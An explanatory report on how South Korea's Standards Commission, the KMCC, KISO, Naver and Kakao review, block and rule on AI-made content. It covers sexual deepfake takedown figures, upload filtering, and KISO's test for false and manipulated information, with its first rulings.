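# How South Korea's Standards Commission, KISO, Naver and Kakao handle AI content

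## Who decides on online content in South Korea

In South Korea, a state reviewer, an industry body and the platforms share the policing of online content. The state reviewer, the Standards Commission, examines illegal content and asks platforms to delete it or network operators to block it. The Korea Internet Self-governance Organization (KISO), a private body founded by the country's web portals in 2009, sets common rules for its member companies and decides cases they find hard. The platforms, chiefly Naver and Kakao, take content down or leave it up based on the law, KISO's rules and their own terms of service.

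This system has no separate process for AI-made content. Which body handles a faked video depends on what it shows and whom it harms, much as it would have for a doctored photograph twenty years ago.

### The Standards Commission

Until the autumn of 2025, the Standards Commission was the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), which reviewed broadcasts and online content. It was established under the same Act as the government's communications regulator, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC). The provisions on the Standards Commission begin at Article 18, in Chapter V of the Act's English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI). According to Asia Economy's *Two Months After BMCC Launch*, a new establishment law took effect on 1 October 2025 and abolished the KCC. The reorganisation gave both bodies new names. The KCSC's successor is the 방송미디어통신심의위원회, roughly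 the "Broadcasting, Media and Communications Review Commission".

The president appoints the members but picks only some of them. President Lee Jae-myung personally nominated Ko Kwang-heon, the present chair, whose term runs from 29 December 2025 to 28 December 2028. The commission elected Ko as its candidate for the chair in March 2026, according to Asia Economy's *President Lee Approves Appointment of Ko Kwangheon as BMCRC Chairperson*. DigitalToday reported that the president approved Kim Woo-seok, a former member of the KCSC, on the recommendation of the Speaker of the National Assembly, who had consulted the People Power Party, the main conservative party. A vote to make Kim a standing member succeeded on 23 March, after an earlier one failed.

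The reorganisation also made the chair a political appointee who goes through a hearing at the National Assembly, whereas the head of the KCSC was formally a civilian. This makes the body's place within the state clearer.

Delays in appointing members can hold up the KCSC's reviews. The commission's fifth term began six months late in 2021, with two of its nine seats still empty. By then, 158,000 cases were waiting for review, Cha reported in *Forced Half Launch of 5th Term Broadcasting Review Committee*.

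Since 31 August 2026 the secretariat has worked in two streams. One uses electronic review to deal quickly with sex crime, drugs, gambling and similar material. The other sends defamation and "harmful" content, which need more discussion, to members meeting in person. *방미심위, 디지털성범죄·마약·도박 ‘전자심의’ 전담 조직 만든다* (박, 2026) also describes a new team that will introduce AI and automation into reviews, and a bureau to handle expanded dispute mediation work.

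The Standards Commission's main instrument is the corrective request (시정요구): a formal decision asking a platform to delete an item, or a network operator to block access to it. "Request" is an accurate word. If a platform ignores one, any compulsion has to come from the regulator, under Article 44-7 of the Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection (the Network Act). The version in force from December 2021, 법제처's *정보통신망 이용촉진 및 정보보호 등에 관한 법률* (2021), gives the regulator two different powers:

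- For obscene material, defamation, threatening messages, malware, illegal gambling, trade in personal data and a few other kinds, the regulator *may* order a platform to stop carrying the item once the Standards Commission has reviewed it. With defamation and threatening messages, it may not do so against the victim's stated wishes.
- For state secrets, breaches of the National Security Act and content that aims at or abets other crimes, the regulator *must* issue the order if a central government agency has asked for action, the Standards Commission has reviewed the item and made a corrective request within seven days, and the platform has not complied.

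The platform normally gets a chance to object before either kind of order. A company that ignores a corrective request about ordinary pornography, for example, therefore risks an order but does not automatically receive one.

### A regulator with almost the same name

The Korea Media and Communications Commission (KMCC), which replaced the KCC, now issues those orders. It has seven members, three of them standing, while the KCC had five, and it absorbed media functions from the science ministry, according to MLex's *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission* (2025). Its chair is Kim Jong-cheol. It deals with questions such as whether to ban children under 14 from social media, as reported in The Korea Times' *Korea's media watchdog floats possible social media ban for children under 14* (2026). The KMCC makes policy and supervises companies, but it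 does not judge individual posts as the Standards Commission does.

The KMCC and the Standards Commission are hard to tell apart in English-language news. Their Korean names differ by one word, 심의 (*simui*, "review"), which appears only in the Standards Commission's name. In English, the KMCC has a fairly stable name, but the press has not settled on one for the Standards Commission. Asia Economy has used "BMCRC" in one headline and "BMCDC" in another, *BMCDC Makes First Personnel Appointments*. DigitalToday has used "Broadcasting Media and Communications Review Committee", "Broadcast Media Telecommunications Review Commission" and the Korean short form "Bangmisim".

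Some reports mix up the bodies. *Platforms Subject to the Misinformation Act* (Lee, 2026), a translated briefing by a KMCC official, calls the regulator the KCC nine months after the KCC ceased to exist, and later calls it the "Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission". It also places one mediation panel first in the "Korea Communications Standards Commission" and then in a "Korea Internet & Communications Commission". The safest way to identify a commission in a report is by what it does. The Standards Commission deletes or blocks particular items, while the KMCC designates companies and fines people.

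### KISO

Under Article 44-2 of the Network Act, anyone who believes that a post defames them or invades their privacy can ask the platform to remove it. If the platform cannot easily tell who is right, it may block the post for up to 30 days, known as a temporary measure. The Act did not give platforms clear criteria for these decisions, and users complained that the measures stifled legitimate speech. In March 2009, seven portal companies set up KISO to work out shared criteria. They were NHN (now Naver), Daum Communications, SK Communications, Yahoo Korea, KT Hitel, Freechal and Hanaro Dream.

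KISO's white paper on its work since 2016 lists 16 members at the end of 2023 (KISO, 2024). Besides the portals, they included discussion forums such as Clien and Ppomppu, and AI firms such as SimSimi, Tunib and Scatter Lab, which runs the character-chat service Zeta. The AI firms joined after KISO reorganised into subcommittees in October 2020 and let companies limit their participation to the areas that concerned them. One subcommittee deals with new technology, and in 2023 KISO adopted ethical guidelines for chatbots.

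KISO's member companies control its board. Chief executives of the main members sit on it, though an outside academic has chaired it since August 2021. The board admits and disciplines members and appoints the policy committee, but KISO's articles of association bar it from making policy decisions. KISO's code stresses financial independence, although the Network Act allows the state to support the self-regulatory work of industry associations. The code also commits KISO to considering only government requests that have a clear legal basis.

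At the end of 2023, the policy committee had five outside members and three company members, from Naver, Kakao and SK Communications. It makes policy decisions, which set rules for all member companies and must be unanimous, and deliberation decisions, which apply the rules to a particular post or search term. A deliberation decision needs the support of two-thirds of the registered members, according to KISO's English introduction to its work. Subcommittees now hear most cases first, but the policy committee can still review them. A case begins when a member company asks for a ruling or a committee member raises an issue.

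KISO cannot force a company to comply, and the white paper gives this as the reason for the unanimity rule. The three biggest members have their own representatives on the committee, so they cannot be bound by a rule that those representatives voted against. KISO also deliberately set only minimum standards. It worried that stricter common standards would narrow the range of opinion online and make every service alike, so each company adds its own rules.

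KISO addressed false content well before the present law. In 2018 it adopted a policy on false posts made to look like news reports. From April 2021 to March 2023 it let its members delete false claims about COVID-19, but only if the World Health Organization or the Korean disease control agency had clearly established that they were false. The special committee that now rules on suspected false and manipulated information has no such outside authority to rely on for most of the content it reviews. The committee includes Hwang Yong-seok and Kim Hyun-kyung, two professors who were already on the policy committee in 2023.

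Naver, Kakao, Daum, Nate and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun have signed a contract to follow KISO's decisions in these newer cases, according to Lee (2026) in *Two Months Since the False and Manipulated Information Act Took Effect*. Each company can choose whether to delete a post, block it, make it less visible or cut off its advertising income.

### Naver, Kakao and the other platforms

Naver runs a search portal where users write blogs, join member-run forums called cafés, answer one another's questions and comment on news. Kakao runs KakaoTalk, the messenger that most of the country uses, which includes open chat rooms that strangers can join. Older sources also list Daum, a portal with its own cafés and news comments, under Kakao, but a separate company, AXZ, now operates it.

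An amendment to the Network Act, in force since 7 July 2026, gives large-scale providers duties concerning false and manipulated information. Large-scale providers are services that averaged at least a million users a day over the last three months of the previous year. The KMCC announced eight such companies on 8 July, then corrected the number to nine because it had left out AXZ, which counts separately from Kakao. The other domestic companies are Naver, Kakao, Nate and the forum site DC Inside, and the foreign ones are Google, Meta, X and TikTok.

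This list differs from the group of companies that work with KISO. DC Inside has the legal duties but did not take part in KISO's first round of rulings. Danggeun did take part, although it is not large enough to have those duties. None of the four foreign companies took part, but KISO was in talks with at least two global technology companies in September 2026.

### Three categories of content

**Illegal information** is content that is illegal to distribute, and the state reviews it. It includes sexual deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos made by putting a real person's face or body into them without consent. Sexual deepfakes accounted for 16,179 of the 33,869 corrective requests on digital sex crime in the first half of 2026 (박, 2026, *올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단*). In August 2026, the Standards Commission also issued corrective requests to block 64 sites that generate AI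 pornography or deepfakes, some of them from photographs of real people (Edaily, 2026, *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단*).

**False and manipulated information** is content that someone spreads knowing it is false or doctored, in order to harm others or gain unfairly, and that infringes personal rights, property rights or the public interest. Platforms decide whether content fits this definition, with KISO's help if they want it, and the courts make the final decision. Shin Young-kyun, the KMCC official who gave the July briefing, said that under the law neither administrative agencies nor the Standards Commission are meant to make this judgement. The KMCC can fine a person up to 1 billion won, but only if a court has already ruled on the content and the person has knowingly spread it at least twice.

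Shin also said that AI generation does not by itself make content false or manipulated. KISO's first round supports this. Companies referred images that looked AI-generated, and the special committee found neither the intent nor the harm that the definition requires.

**Content that only a platform's own terms forbid** covers everything else a company chooses to remove. A possible example is a video that circulated in November 2026, in which Lee Jae-yong of Samsung and Chey Tae-won of SK appear to dance to a girl group's song. *웃고 넘긴 AI 딥페이크, 누군가에겐 범죄…플랫폼 책임 어디까지* (박, 2026) explained that the dance never happened and the faces are AI fakes. The video is not sexual and would probably pass as parody, which KISO's guideline exempts, so any rule against it is likely to be in a service's own terms.

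Small changes to the video would put it in a different category. If someone had made it to push up a share price by showing the two men announcing a merger, it would appear to be false and manipulated information. If someone had altered it to show them naked, it would be illegal.

The categories overlap in cases of defamation. The Network Act counts defamation as illegal information if the poster means to disparage someone, and a fabricated video that ruins a person's reputation can also meet every part of the definition of false and manipulated information. The victim might ask the platform for a temporary measure, report the clip as false, or complain to the Standards Commission. The overlap affected KISO's first cases. It made no final ruling on four of the first 27 posts that companies referred to it, because those posts had already come down or were under temporary measures for defamation.

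Under the amended law, disputes over both illegal information and false and manipulated information now go to the same mediation panel, which sits inside the Standards Commission. The panel does not decide whether a platform must delete a post as false, but someone who wants to sue an anonymous poster can ask it to obtain the poster's details. A platform that refuses to hand them over faces a fine of up to 10 million won. The law leaves platforms and judges to decide whether a post is false, but the state still has a role in these cases through the Commission.

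## How illegal deepfakes are reported, reviewed and removed

People often learn about a sexual deepfake of themselves from someone else. In a case that the Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea published in 2025, a friend told the victim that a sexual image with the victim's face was circulating in a Telegram chat room. Someone had made it from an ordinary photo on the victim's social media account. 김 and 안 (2026) recount in *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* that the victim went to the Central Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center. The centre used the chat room's address to obtain the image, put the victim in touch with the police and a local support organisation, and kept watching for new copies.

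The centre counted 1,616 victims of faked or edited sexual images in 2025, up from 1,384 in 2024. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 91% of them.

A victim can also report the post to the site that carries it, or ask the Standards Commission to review it. Whichever they choose, they should first save the post's address, screenshots and any related messages, because the police will need evidence that may disappear with the post. Someone who suspects that an image is circulating but does not have its address can ask the centre to look for it.

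### From a report to a block

The Standards Commission takes reports around the clock and also searches for material itself. It first asks the site's operator to delete the item, without a formal ruling. If the operator complies, the removal counts as a voluntary action. There were 18,643 voluntary actions in the first half of 2026, nearly double the previous year's figure, according to 박. They cover illegally filmed footage as well as deepfakes.

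Informal requests can work even with a platform outside Korea. In 2020 the KCSC asked Telegram to act on 133 group chats spreading sexual material, and Telegram deleted 87 of them, as Koo reported in *KCSC Deletes 133 Telegram Group Chats*. The other 46 went to the KCSC's Digital Sexual Crime Deliberation Subcommittee.

If an operator does nothing, the case still goes to the subcommittee, which can issue a corrective request. The request goes to the platform if it is Korean, or to Korean network operators if the item is on a foreign server. The Standards Commission also asks the major foreign platforms to stop such items from spreading.

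Most sexual deepfakes that reach formal review seem to be on foreign sites. The Standards Commission reviewed 17,378 sexual deepfakes between January and August 2026. Of these, 138 were on X and 124 on Telegram, according to 유 (2026), in *끊이지 않는 딥페이크 성범죄물…8개월만에 작년 심의 건수 추월*. The remaining 17,116 fall under "other", which includes foreign porn sites and file-sharing sites. These numbers are a poor guide to where deepfakes circulate, because a post that a platform deletes on request may never reach formal review, and an unreported image in a closed chat room will not reach it either.

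Kim Byung-joon, who leads the Standards Commission's team for preventing the spread of such material, said that foreign sites rarely delete anything when the commission asks and that it has no practical way to compel them. The Korea Times reported his remarks, made at an Amnesty International forum, in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). A block leaves the original online, where people can still reach it or copy it through foreign servers. Deletion was already rare by 2020, when Koo's *Rep. Heo Eun-ah* reported that only 148 of the 68,172 digital sex crime items the commission had reviewed were deleted.

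Blocks also fail to keep up with the sites. In August 2026 the government published an analysis of 34,628 sites that the support centre had come across since 2018 while helping victims. 서 (2026), in *정부, '불법사이트 특별수사팀' 신설*, gives the results:

- 6,683 of the sites were still running.
- 3,832 of those opened on an ordinary Korean connection, and the other 2,851 needed a virtual private network (VPN), which gets round the block.
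- The analysts found 385 groups of sites that each seemed to have a single operator, and some of these operators ran more than 20 sites at once.

These sites carry filmed abuse as well as deepfakes. Many operators avoid blocks by moving to a new domain name, and the Standards Commission then has to start again. The government wants the commission to treat a copy of a blocked site as already reviewed. It also plans to let the gender equality minister ask network operators directly for an emergency block when a site keeps ignoring deletion requests.

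The 64 AI generators that the Standards Commission moved to block in August 2026 were also foreign, according to the OECD's *South Korea Blocks 64 AI Deepfake Porn Sites for Rights Violations*. The Commission's staff found them through focused monitoring. Blocking a generator could prevent new images from being made, which a request about an individual post cannot do. But as with any other block, a user with a VPN can still reach the site.

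The Standards Commission says it refers distributors and sites to the police as soon as it identifies them. In a 2025 crackdown on online sex crime, police detected 1,553 deepfake offences, more than in any other category. They caught 3,557 people across all categories, about half of them teenagers. Police often depend on foreign companies to identify suspects. They sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messengers and platforms and got answers to about 58% of them, according to The Korea Times. Lee Eun-ui, a lawyer who represents victims, told 김 and 안 that victims do much of the work of finding clues themselves.

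### The 24-hour target

The target times for removal date from the summer of 2024, when doctored sexual images of Korean women were spreading through Telegram. On 28 August, Ryu Hee-rim, then chair of the KCSC, announced emergency measures, described in Asia Economy's *KCSC "Deepfake Sexual Crime Reports Accepted 24/7"*. Counsellors on the 1377 hotline would take deepfake reports at any time. The KCSC would more than double its staff monitoring Telegram and other social networks, and make more use of electronic review so that it could issue a corrective request in time for deletion or blocking within 24 hours.

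On the same day, the KCSC signed an agreement with the Seoul city government, which runs its own support centre for victims. The centre had been submitting evidence separately for each deletion request. According to Asia Economy's *Seoul City and Korea Communications Standards Commission Jointly Respond to Deepfake*, the agreement linked the two bodies' systems so that the centre could send many cases at once, again with the aim of removal or blocking within 24 hours. Seoul also opened a chat room where two officers advised victims on reporting and collecting evidence.

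The city has since automated its part of the work. According to Smart City Korea (2025), its AI system takes six minutes to find a video on social media and report it for deletion, which used to take three hours. The six minutes don't include removing the video, which someone else still has to do.

Telegram had no office in Korea, so the KCSC had to negotiate. At a meeting on 27 September 2024, Telegram promised to remove deepfake pornography immediately, set up a hotline with the KCSC and hold regular meetings. It had already taken down 148 items at the KCSC's request between 3 and 25 September, The Korea Times (2024) reported. In November the government threatened to class Telegram as a provider of material harmful to young people, which would oblige the company to appoint a youth protection officer or face sanctions such as fines, according to Asia Economy's *Platforms Face Fines for Failing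 to Block Distribution of Deepfake Crime Content*.

The 24-hour target applies to the authorities' part of the process and excludes the time before anyone notices an image, which may be much longer. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, also points out that an image can keep spreading while a platform checks whether a reported post violates someone's rights.

### The 2025 backlog and the figures

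A year after the emergency measures, the KCSC was falling behind. On 26 September 2025, ZDNet Korea reported a complaint that reports of digital sex crime had passed 7,000 and that the KCSC could not respond. The cause was probably a shortage of members. Empty seats had already caused the backlog of 2021, the KCSC was days from being replaced, and its successor's current chair did not start until late December.

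The yearly figures that 유 reports are consistent with a stoppage:

| Year | Sexual deepfakes reviewed |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 15,808 |
| 2026, January to August | 17,378 |

The number of cases fell in 2025, even though the year began with a surge. MLex's *AI evolution leads to surge in deepfake sex-crime video cases* (2025) reports that the KCSC received 9,443 takedown requests for suspected sexual deepfakes in the first quarter, up 167% from 3,541 a year earlier. If that count is comparable with the annual one, the other nine months produced only about 6,400 cases. I doubt deepfakes became that much rarer during a surge, so the KCSC more likely reviewed fewer of them.

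It is not entirely clear what the yearly figures measure, because the Korean article calls them reviews, while The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) describes the same numbers as cases received. The figures also partly reflect how actively the authorities look for deepfakes. The KCSC said its crackdown since 2023 had contributed to the rise in early 2025.

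박 reports 16,179 corrective requests on sexual deepfakes in the first half of 2026, but that figure is almost certainly a misprint. Adding it to the 18,604 requests on illegally filmed footage and 86 on other material gives exactly 1,000 more than the article's own total. The article also puts the deepfakes' share at 44.8%, which fits a count of 15,179.

By October, the Standards Commission had issued 19,197 corrective requests on deepfakes, according to 김 and 안. Based on the corrected figure, it issued about 2,500 a month in the first half of the year, then only about 4,000 in total over the next three or four months. It may have spent early 2026 clearing old reports.

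Most of the deepfakes in the half-year count put the faces of Korean celebrities, such as pop idols, into pornographic videos. The support centre's figures count people who came forward for help, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.

### What Naver and Kakao do

Naver has a report centre for posts on its services. Users choose a category, such as harmful posts, illegally filmed material, false election information or impersonation. They enter their name, date of birth and user ID, the post's address and an explanation. To report one of Kakao's short videos, users open a menu in the corner of the post and pick a reason such as spam, sexual content or abuse. Some reasons require supporting documents.

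Neither company has a separate report category for deepfakes, and neither do the large foreign platforms. 박 explains that sexual and violent deepfakes already break the rules on obscene or violent posts, so the platforms see no need for one. This makes sense for removal, because a moderator can take down an image without working out how someone made it. But the report categories alone cannot show how many complaints concern AI-made content.

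Naver relies on its terms of service and on existing law, including the Network Act and the laws on sexual violence and the protection of minors. It deletes posts that break the rules and may restrict the user's account. Kakao pays particular attention to labels, following the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. It labels AI-made short videos in KakaoTalk and asks for a correction when a label is missing. Labels can keep viewers from mistaking a harmless fake for a real video, but they don't help victims of sexual deepfakes.

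### Filtering known footage

The Telecommunications Business Act also requires platforms to take technical measures to stop illegally filmed material before anyone sees it. The KMCC can fine a company that fails to do so or order it to correct the failure.

The main technique is matching uploads against videos that the Standards Commission has already found illegal. Software turns each illegal video into a digital fingerprint, a short code that describes what the video looks like. When someone uploads a video, the platform computes its fingerprint and refuses the upload if the fingerprint is close enough to a stored one. A video can still match after compression or a change of file format, though heavy editing may prevent a match.

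A newly made deepfake has no stored fingerprint, so the filter misses it. The filter can recognise it only after someone has found it and the Standards Commission has ruled on it, so a backlog of reviews also delays filtering. Anyone with a generator can make another video of the same person, with a new fingerprint, in minutes. Seoul's monitoring system had a similar limitation in 2024 because it needed an existing video to search for similar ones. The city therefore planned a second tool, Seoul Safe Eye, to recognise deepfakes directly.

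The national government is taking the same approach. In June 2026, the KMCC and two ministries agreed to check reported videos first with AI detection software and to use the results when deciding on deletion, blocking and help for victims (홍, 2026, *방미통위·행안부·성평등부, AI로 딥페이크 범죄 대응*). This should speed up the handling of reports, but someone still has to report the video.

Companies covered by the filtering duty must publish a transparency report each year. It covers social networks, forums, chat services, search portals and similar services with annual revenue of at least 1 billion won or at least 100,000 users a day, as well as file-sharing services. 박 (2026), in *지난해 성착취물 불법동영상 14만건 삭제됐다*, and Kim (2026), in *Naver, Google, and Kakao Removed or Blocked 140,000 Cases*, report the combined results of 83 companies for 2025:

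- They received 185,662 reports, 17.7% fewer than in 2024.
- They removed or blocked 140,996 items, 22.2% fewer than in 2024.
- They stopped more than a million uploads in advance.

The reports outnumber the removals because some were duplicates and others concerned posts that were already gone or material that was not illegal. The totals combine deepfakes with filmed footage and child abuse material, and do not show how much Naver or Kakao removed.

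The KMCC attributes the fall in removals to better filtering. That may be part of the reason, since a blocked upload never becomes a post that someone has to report. But the figures would also fall if people who share this material moved to foreign sites that file no reports, and the Standards Commission's caseload suggests that much of it is there. The million blocked uploads are also hard to interpret, because one person trying to post the same known video fifty times could account for fifty of them.

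### Election deepfakes

Election deepfakes follow a different process, in which the National Election Commission asks the portals to remove them and KISO coordinates its member companies' response. The Public Official Election Act bans campaigning with realistic AI-made video, images or sound during the 90 days before a vote, even if the material is labelled. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March.

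The date and purpose of an election video therefore matter, unlike those of a sexual deepfake. A labelled AI video of a candidate giving a speech could be lawful campaign material in February and illegal a month later. Fast removal is even more important for election videos, because deleting one after polling day cannot change the votes it influenced. A fake about a politician that falls outside the ban may still count as false and manipulated information.

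## How Naver, Kakao and KISO judge false and AI-manipulated posts

Since 7 July 2026, anyone has been able to report a post on a large platform as false and manipulated information. The platform's operator receives the report and can ask KISO's special committee for a ruling if it finds the case too hard to decide.

### What the law requires of the nine companies

The amended Network Act requires large-scale providers to have a procedure for these reports, but it mostly leaves the standards to them. The KMCC briefing that Lee published in July and Digital Today's *Self regulation on false manipulated information gains pace* describe the main duties:

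- Each company must write and follow its own policy on illegal information and on false and manipulated information.
- When a report arrives, the company must tell the person who sent it that it has received it.
- If the company acts on the post, it must tell both that person and the poster what it did.
- Every six months, it must publish a report on this work.

Anyone who reported or wrote the post can object to the company if they disagree with the outcome. They can then apply to the Standards Commission's mediation panel, and after that go to court.

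The KMCC has little power to make companies adopt a policy. The Act sets no deadline for adopting one and no penalty for not having one, so Shin Young-kyun could only say that the KMCC would ask companies to hurry. The KMCC can check afterwards whether a company is carrying out its policy properly.

The penalties for false and manipulated information apply to the people who post it. Fines start at 5 million won, and a court can also order some posters to pay up to five times the victim's loss. Shin said the higher damages were meant for influential publishers who spread falsehoods for profit. These damages don't apply to information published in the public interest, or to someone who had good reason to believe the information was true.

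A fine depends on an earlier court ruling, so the KMCC has to decide whether a new post contains the same information the court ruled on, for example when someone has only changed the background of a picture. Anyone with an image generator can make dozens of such variants in an afternoon, and whether a fine can cover them may depend largely on how strictly the KMCC interprets "same".

The Act also brings in outside fact-checkers, though Shin said working with them was optional. In July 2026, the broadcaster JTBC was the only Korean organisation certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, and about three others had applied. Naver and Kakao had shown no interest in an agreement with JTBC. The KMCC was seeking about 2.8 billion won to support fact-checkers through an Information Transparency Center that did not exist yet.

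Naver and Kakao adapted their existing systems for reporting obscene material and content harmful to minors. According to 정 (2026), in *'허위정보법 적용' 네이버-카카오, 신고 체계 정비 분주*, they revised some report categories and procedures. An industry source said there were no plans yet to hire more staff to handle the new reports. That may be a problem, because judging whether a restaurant review is a deliberate lie takes longer than recognising pornography.

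Shin did not expect platforms to detect every AI fake. He said they can act only on what current technology lets them determine. A company that can't tell whether a video is real may therefore leave it up.

### KISO's guideline

KISO, a private body, presented a draft guideline at a seminar on 13 May 2026. KISO (2026) announced the final version on 19 June, and its members, starting with Naver and Kakao, have applied it since the law took effect. Hwang Chang-geun, a law professor on KISO's policy committee, told the seminar that courts might also use the guideline in damages cases, and that the KMCC might use it to set fines.

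The guideline covers only publicly available information. The Act could be read more broadly, since it lets people report anything false that circulates on a provider's network. KISO excluded messengers, email and private notes to protect the secrecy of communications, and because a rule for private messages would be hard to carry out. The guideline therefore covers KakaoTalk's open chat rooms but not its private chats, as Kim explained in *Excluding Private KakaoTalk and Email Messages, Only ‘Publicly Available Information’*. If someone sends a fake video to a family group chat, the guideline doesn't apply, but it does if a relative then posts the video in an open room.

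KISO applies the definition of false and manipulated information as a three-part test. The content must be false or manipulated, the poster must have had the required knowledge and intent, and the post must infringe someone's rights or the public interest.

For the first part, reviewers look at the core message and the overall context. A wrong date in an otherwise accurate post does not make it false.

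This part of the test also covers AI content. An image or video altered with AI or ordinary editing software counts as "manipulated" only if it has a deceptive appearance that could lead users to mistake it for fact, so an AI image that nobody would take for a photograph should not count. Kim Hyun-kyung, a member of the special committee, said that reviewers also consider whether someone has distorted the context by cutting out part of the material, rearranging times and places, or attributing it to the wrong source. A real photograph with a false caption could therefore count as manipulated.

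Intent is harder to establish, because a moderator sees only the post and perhaps the account's history. Money Today's *While fake political news was expected to be the focus* lists some of the signs that KISO uses:

- The poster repeatedly targets a particular person.
- The poster has removed or altered marks that would let readers check the source.
- Bots or macros are spreading the post in an organised way.
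- The victim has asked for deletion, and the poster has refused and kept spreading it.

The test applies to people who share false content as well as those who make it. Someone who shares another person's deepfake can meet it only if they know the video is fake. Someone who sincerely believes a hoax does not meet the second part, however much damage the hoax does, so a company that wants to remove their post needs another ground, such as defamation or its own terms of service.

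KISO also interprets "the public interest" narrowly. Otherwise, a company could remove almost any false statement about politics or health without identifying anyone the statement had harmed.

Exemptions cover opinions, value judgements, minor factual errors, clearly fictional works, and unresolved academic or scientific disputes. The Act itself exempts satire and parody. A questioner at the July briefing pointed out that the KMCC's manual nevertheless allows satire to be covered in some circumstances. Shin would not say which, arguing that if the government drew the line, it could amount to setting the standard for falsehood. He left the decision to the companies and the courts.

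When a post meets the test, the company can act on it and restrict the poster's account. It can also add a warning or further information. A warning seems useful when a moderator can't establish who made a suspicious video or why.

The guideline lets companies refuse reports from people who misuse the system. They can reject repeated reports of much the same thing, reports sent with automated tools, reports made as part of an organised or malicious campaign against a target, and reports meant to silence a particular person. Without such limits, a fan club or a political group could send moderators large numbers of complaints about a critic.

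The special committee's members are specialists in law, media, journalism and technology. Its caseload depends on which posts the companies choose to send it.

### The first rulings

The committee announced its first results on 2 September 2026. It had ruled on 23 of the 27 posts that companies referred to it, and none of the 23 met the test.

Of the 27 posts, 19 described, reviewed or advertised products and services. They dealt with restaurants, travel agencies, cosmetic treatments and discounts. Kim Min-ho, who chairs the committee, had expected political disputes. KISO did not publish the number of referrals from each company, because it thought the figures could indirectly indicate each company's user numbers or market share.

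Some of the 23 posts were false or manipulated, but the committee did not find the intent or infringement that the test also requires. Examples in Lee's report of the briefing include a guesthouse listing illustrated with the lobby of a luxury hotel abroad, a post that promoted a substance as a cure-all and cited unrelated treatment cases, and images that looked AI-generated or composited.

The first posts to meet the test came three weeks later. On 22 September the committee found that three of another 11 posts were false and manipulated information, according to 변 (2026), in *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다…입법조사처는 “규제 재정비 필요”*:

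- An advertisement for earth beds claimed that South Korea had the most tuberculosis in the world and that heated concrete floors were the cause.
- A business presented photographs of another company's work as its own.
- A post used an AI-made newspaper page to distort the history of the May 18 democracy movement.

KISO asked its members to delete the posts and block access to them. This appears to be the latest round so far.

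The two rounds are hard to reconcile, because the guesthouse and the business with the stolen photographs both used someone else's pictures to attract customers, yet only the second post met the test. Perhaps the difference is that the business harmed an identifiable victim by taking credit for a competitor's work, whereas the foreign hotel probably lost nothing.

The two health claims are harder to tell apart because both posts promoted something with bad medical evidence. The earth-bed advertisement made a specific, checkable claim about national disease rates, and the seller stood to gain if readers believed it. But someone promoting a cure-all may well have a financial motive too. The committee may have become more willing to infer unfair gain from an advertisement, or the full posts may have differed in ways the short descriptions omit.

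The three posts KISO ruled on in two rounds also seem very few compared with its earlier work on COVID-19. KISO's *코로나19 허위조작정보 5건 중 4건은 ‘백신 괴담’* (2021) reported that members had acted on 1,538 false posts about the disease between late April and October 2021, 1,210 of them about vaccines. That count included everything the members removed or restricted under the policy, while the 2026 rulings cover only posts that a company found too hard to judge alone. Naver and Kakao may have deleted many clearer cases without asking KISO, and their six-monthly reports should show whether they did. If the companies count from 7 July, the first full reporting period ends in early January 2027.

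### The May 18 newspaper page

In May 1980, people in the city of Gwangju rose up against martial law under General Chun Doo-hwan, and soldiers killed many of them. Some South Koreans still claim that North Korean agents were behind the uprising. The official May 18 truth commission and other inquiries have found this false.

The Asia Business Daily's *AI-Generated 'May 18 Fake Newspaper' Spreads Online* reports that a picture of a newspaper page making this claim began to spread on social media on 21 May 2026, three days after the anniversary. The page carried the masthead of the Gwangju Ilbo, a real regional daily, and the date 20 May 1980. According to its headline, agents directed by the North had seized an armoury and attacked the troops. But no newspaper called the Gwangju Ilbo existed in May 1980. Some users pointed this out in the comments, while others replied that the page's account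 of May 18 was true.

The post that KISO's committee ruled on in September was very probably a copy of this page or something close to it. AI was involved in both this post and the AI-looking images from the first round, but the outcomes were different.

Both met the first part of the test. The images looked real enough to mislead, and the committee treated them as false or manipulated. The newspaper page also imitated a trusted source, with a masthead, date and layout that could lead readers to take it for a report from the time. Official inquiries had already rejected its central claim, so the committee did not have to settle the history itself.

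The committee had no evidence that the people who posted the first-round images meant to harm anyone or gain unfairly. Intent is easier to infer for the newspaper page, because whoever made it had to choose a masthead and a date and write a headline accusing the people of Gwangju of working with spies. Someone who only shared the page might have believed it, so the committee would need other evidence of intent, such as repeated posting or a refusal to take it down.

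The committee also could not confirm that the images caused any harm. The newspaper page, by contrast, accused the victims of the uprising and damaged the reputation of an uninvolved newspaper. It may also have harmed the public interest, even under KISO's narrow interpretation of that term.

The deceptive-appearance rule might not cover some other composites that spread that week. One put Chun's photograph into a mock Starbucks advertisement for a "Tank Day", after the company had caused controversy with an event of that name. The picture offended many people, but it would not count as manipulated information if viewers could see that it was a joke. A platform could still remove it under its own terms.

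The police acted on the newspaper page long before KISO. On 22 May the National Police Agency announced that it was looking for the authors and would also request deletion and blocking, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"May 18 Democratic Uprising, Espionage Involvement" Police Track Down Post Authors*. Two days later, Gwangju police booked a woman in her fifties accused of posting the page in the early hours of 21 May. The Asia Business Daily's *Fake News Claiming May 18 Was a 'Spy Operation' Spread Online* lists the suspected offences as defamation, obstruction of business and breaking the Special Act on the May 18 Democratization Movement, which punishes false claims about the uprising. Police were also investigating 37 accounts and had asked since 22 May for 240 posts to be deleted or blocked. Those figures cover false claims about May 18 in general, so they do not show how many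 copies of the newspaper page were removed.

This was unusually active enforcement of the Special Act. According to 소 (2026), *모욕·왜곡 쏟아져도… 5·18 특별법 ‘무용지물’*, police had sent only about 50 suspects to prosecutors under the Act in five years, mostly in Gwangju. Someone who posted the same claim from elsewhere in the country was probably much less likely to be referred to prosecutors.

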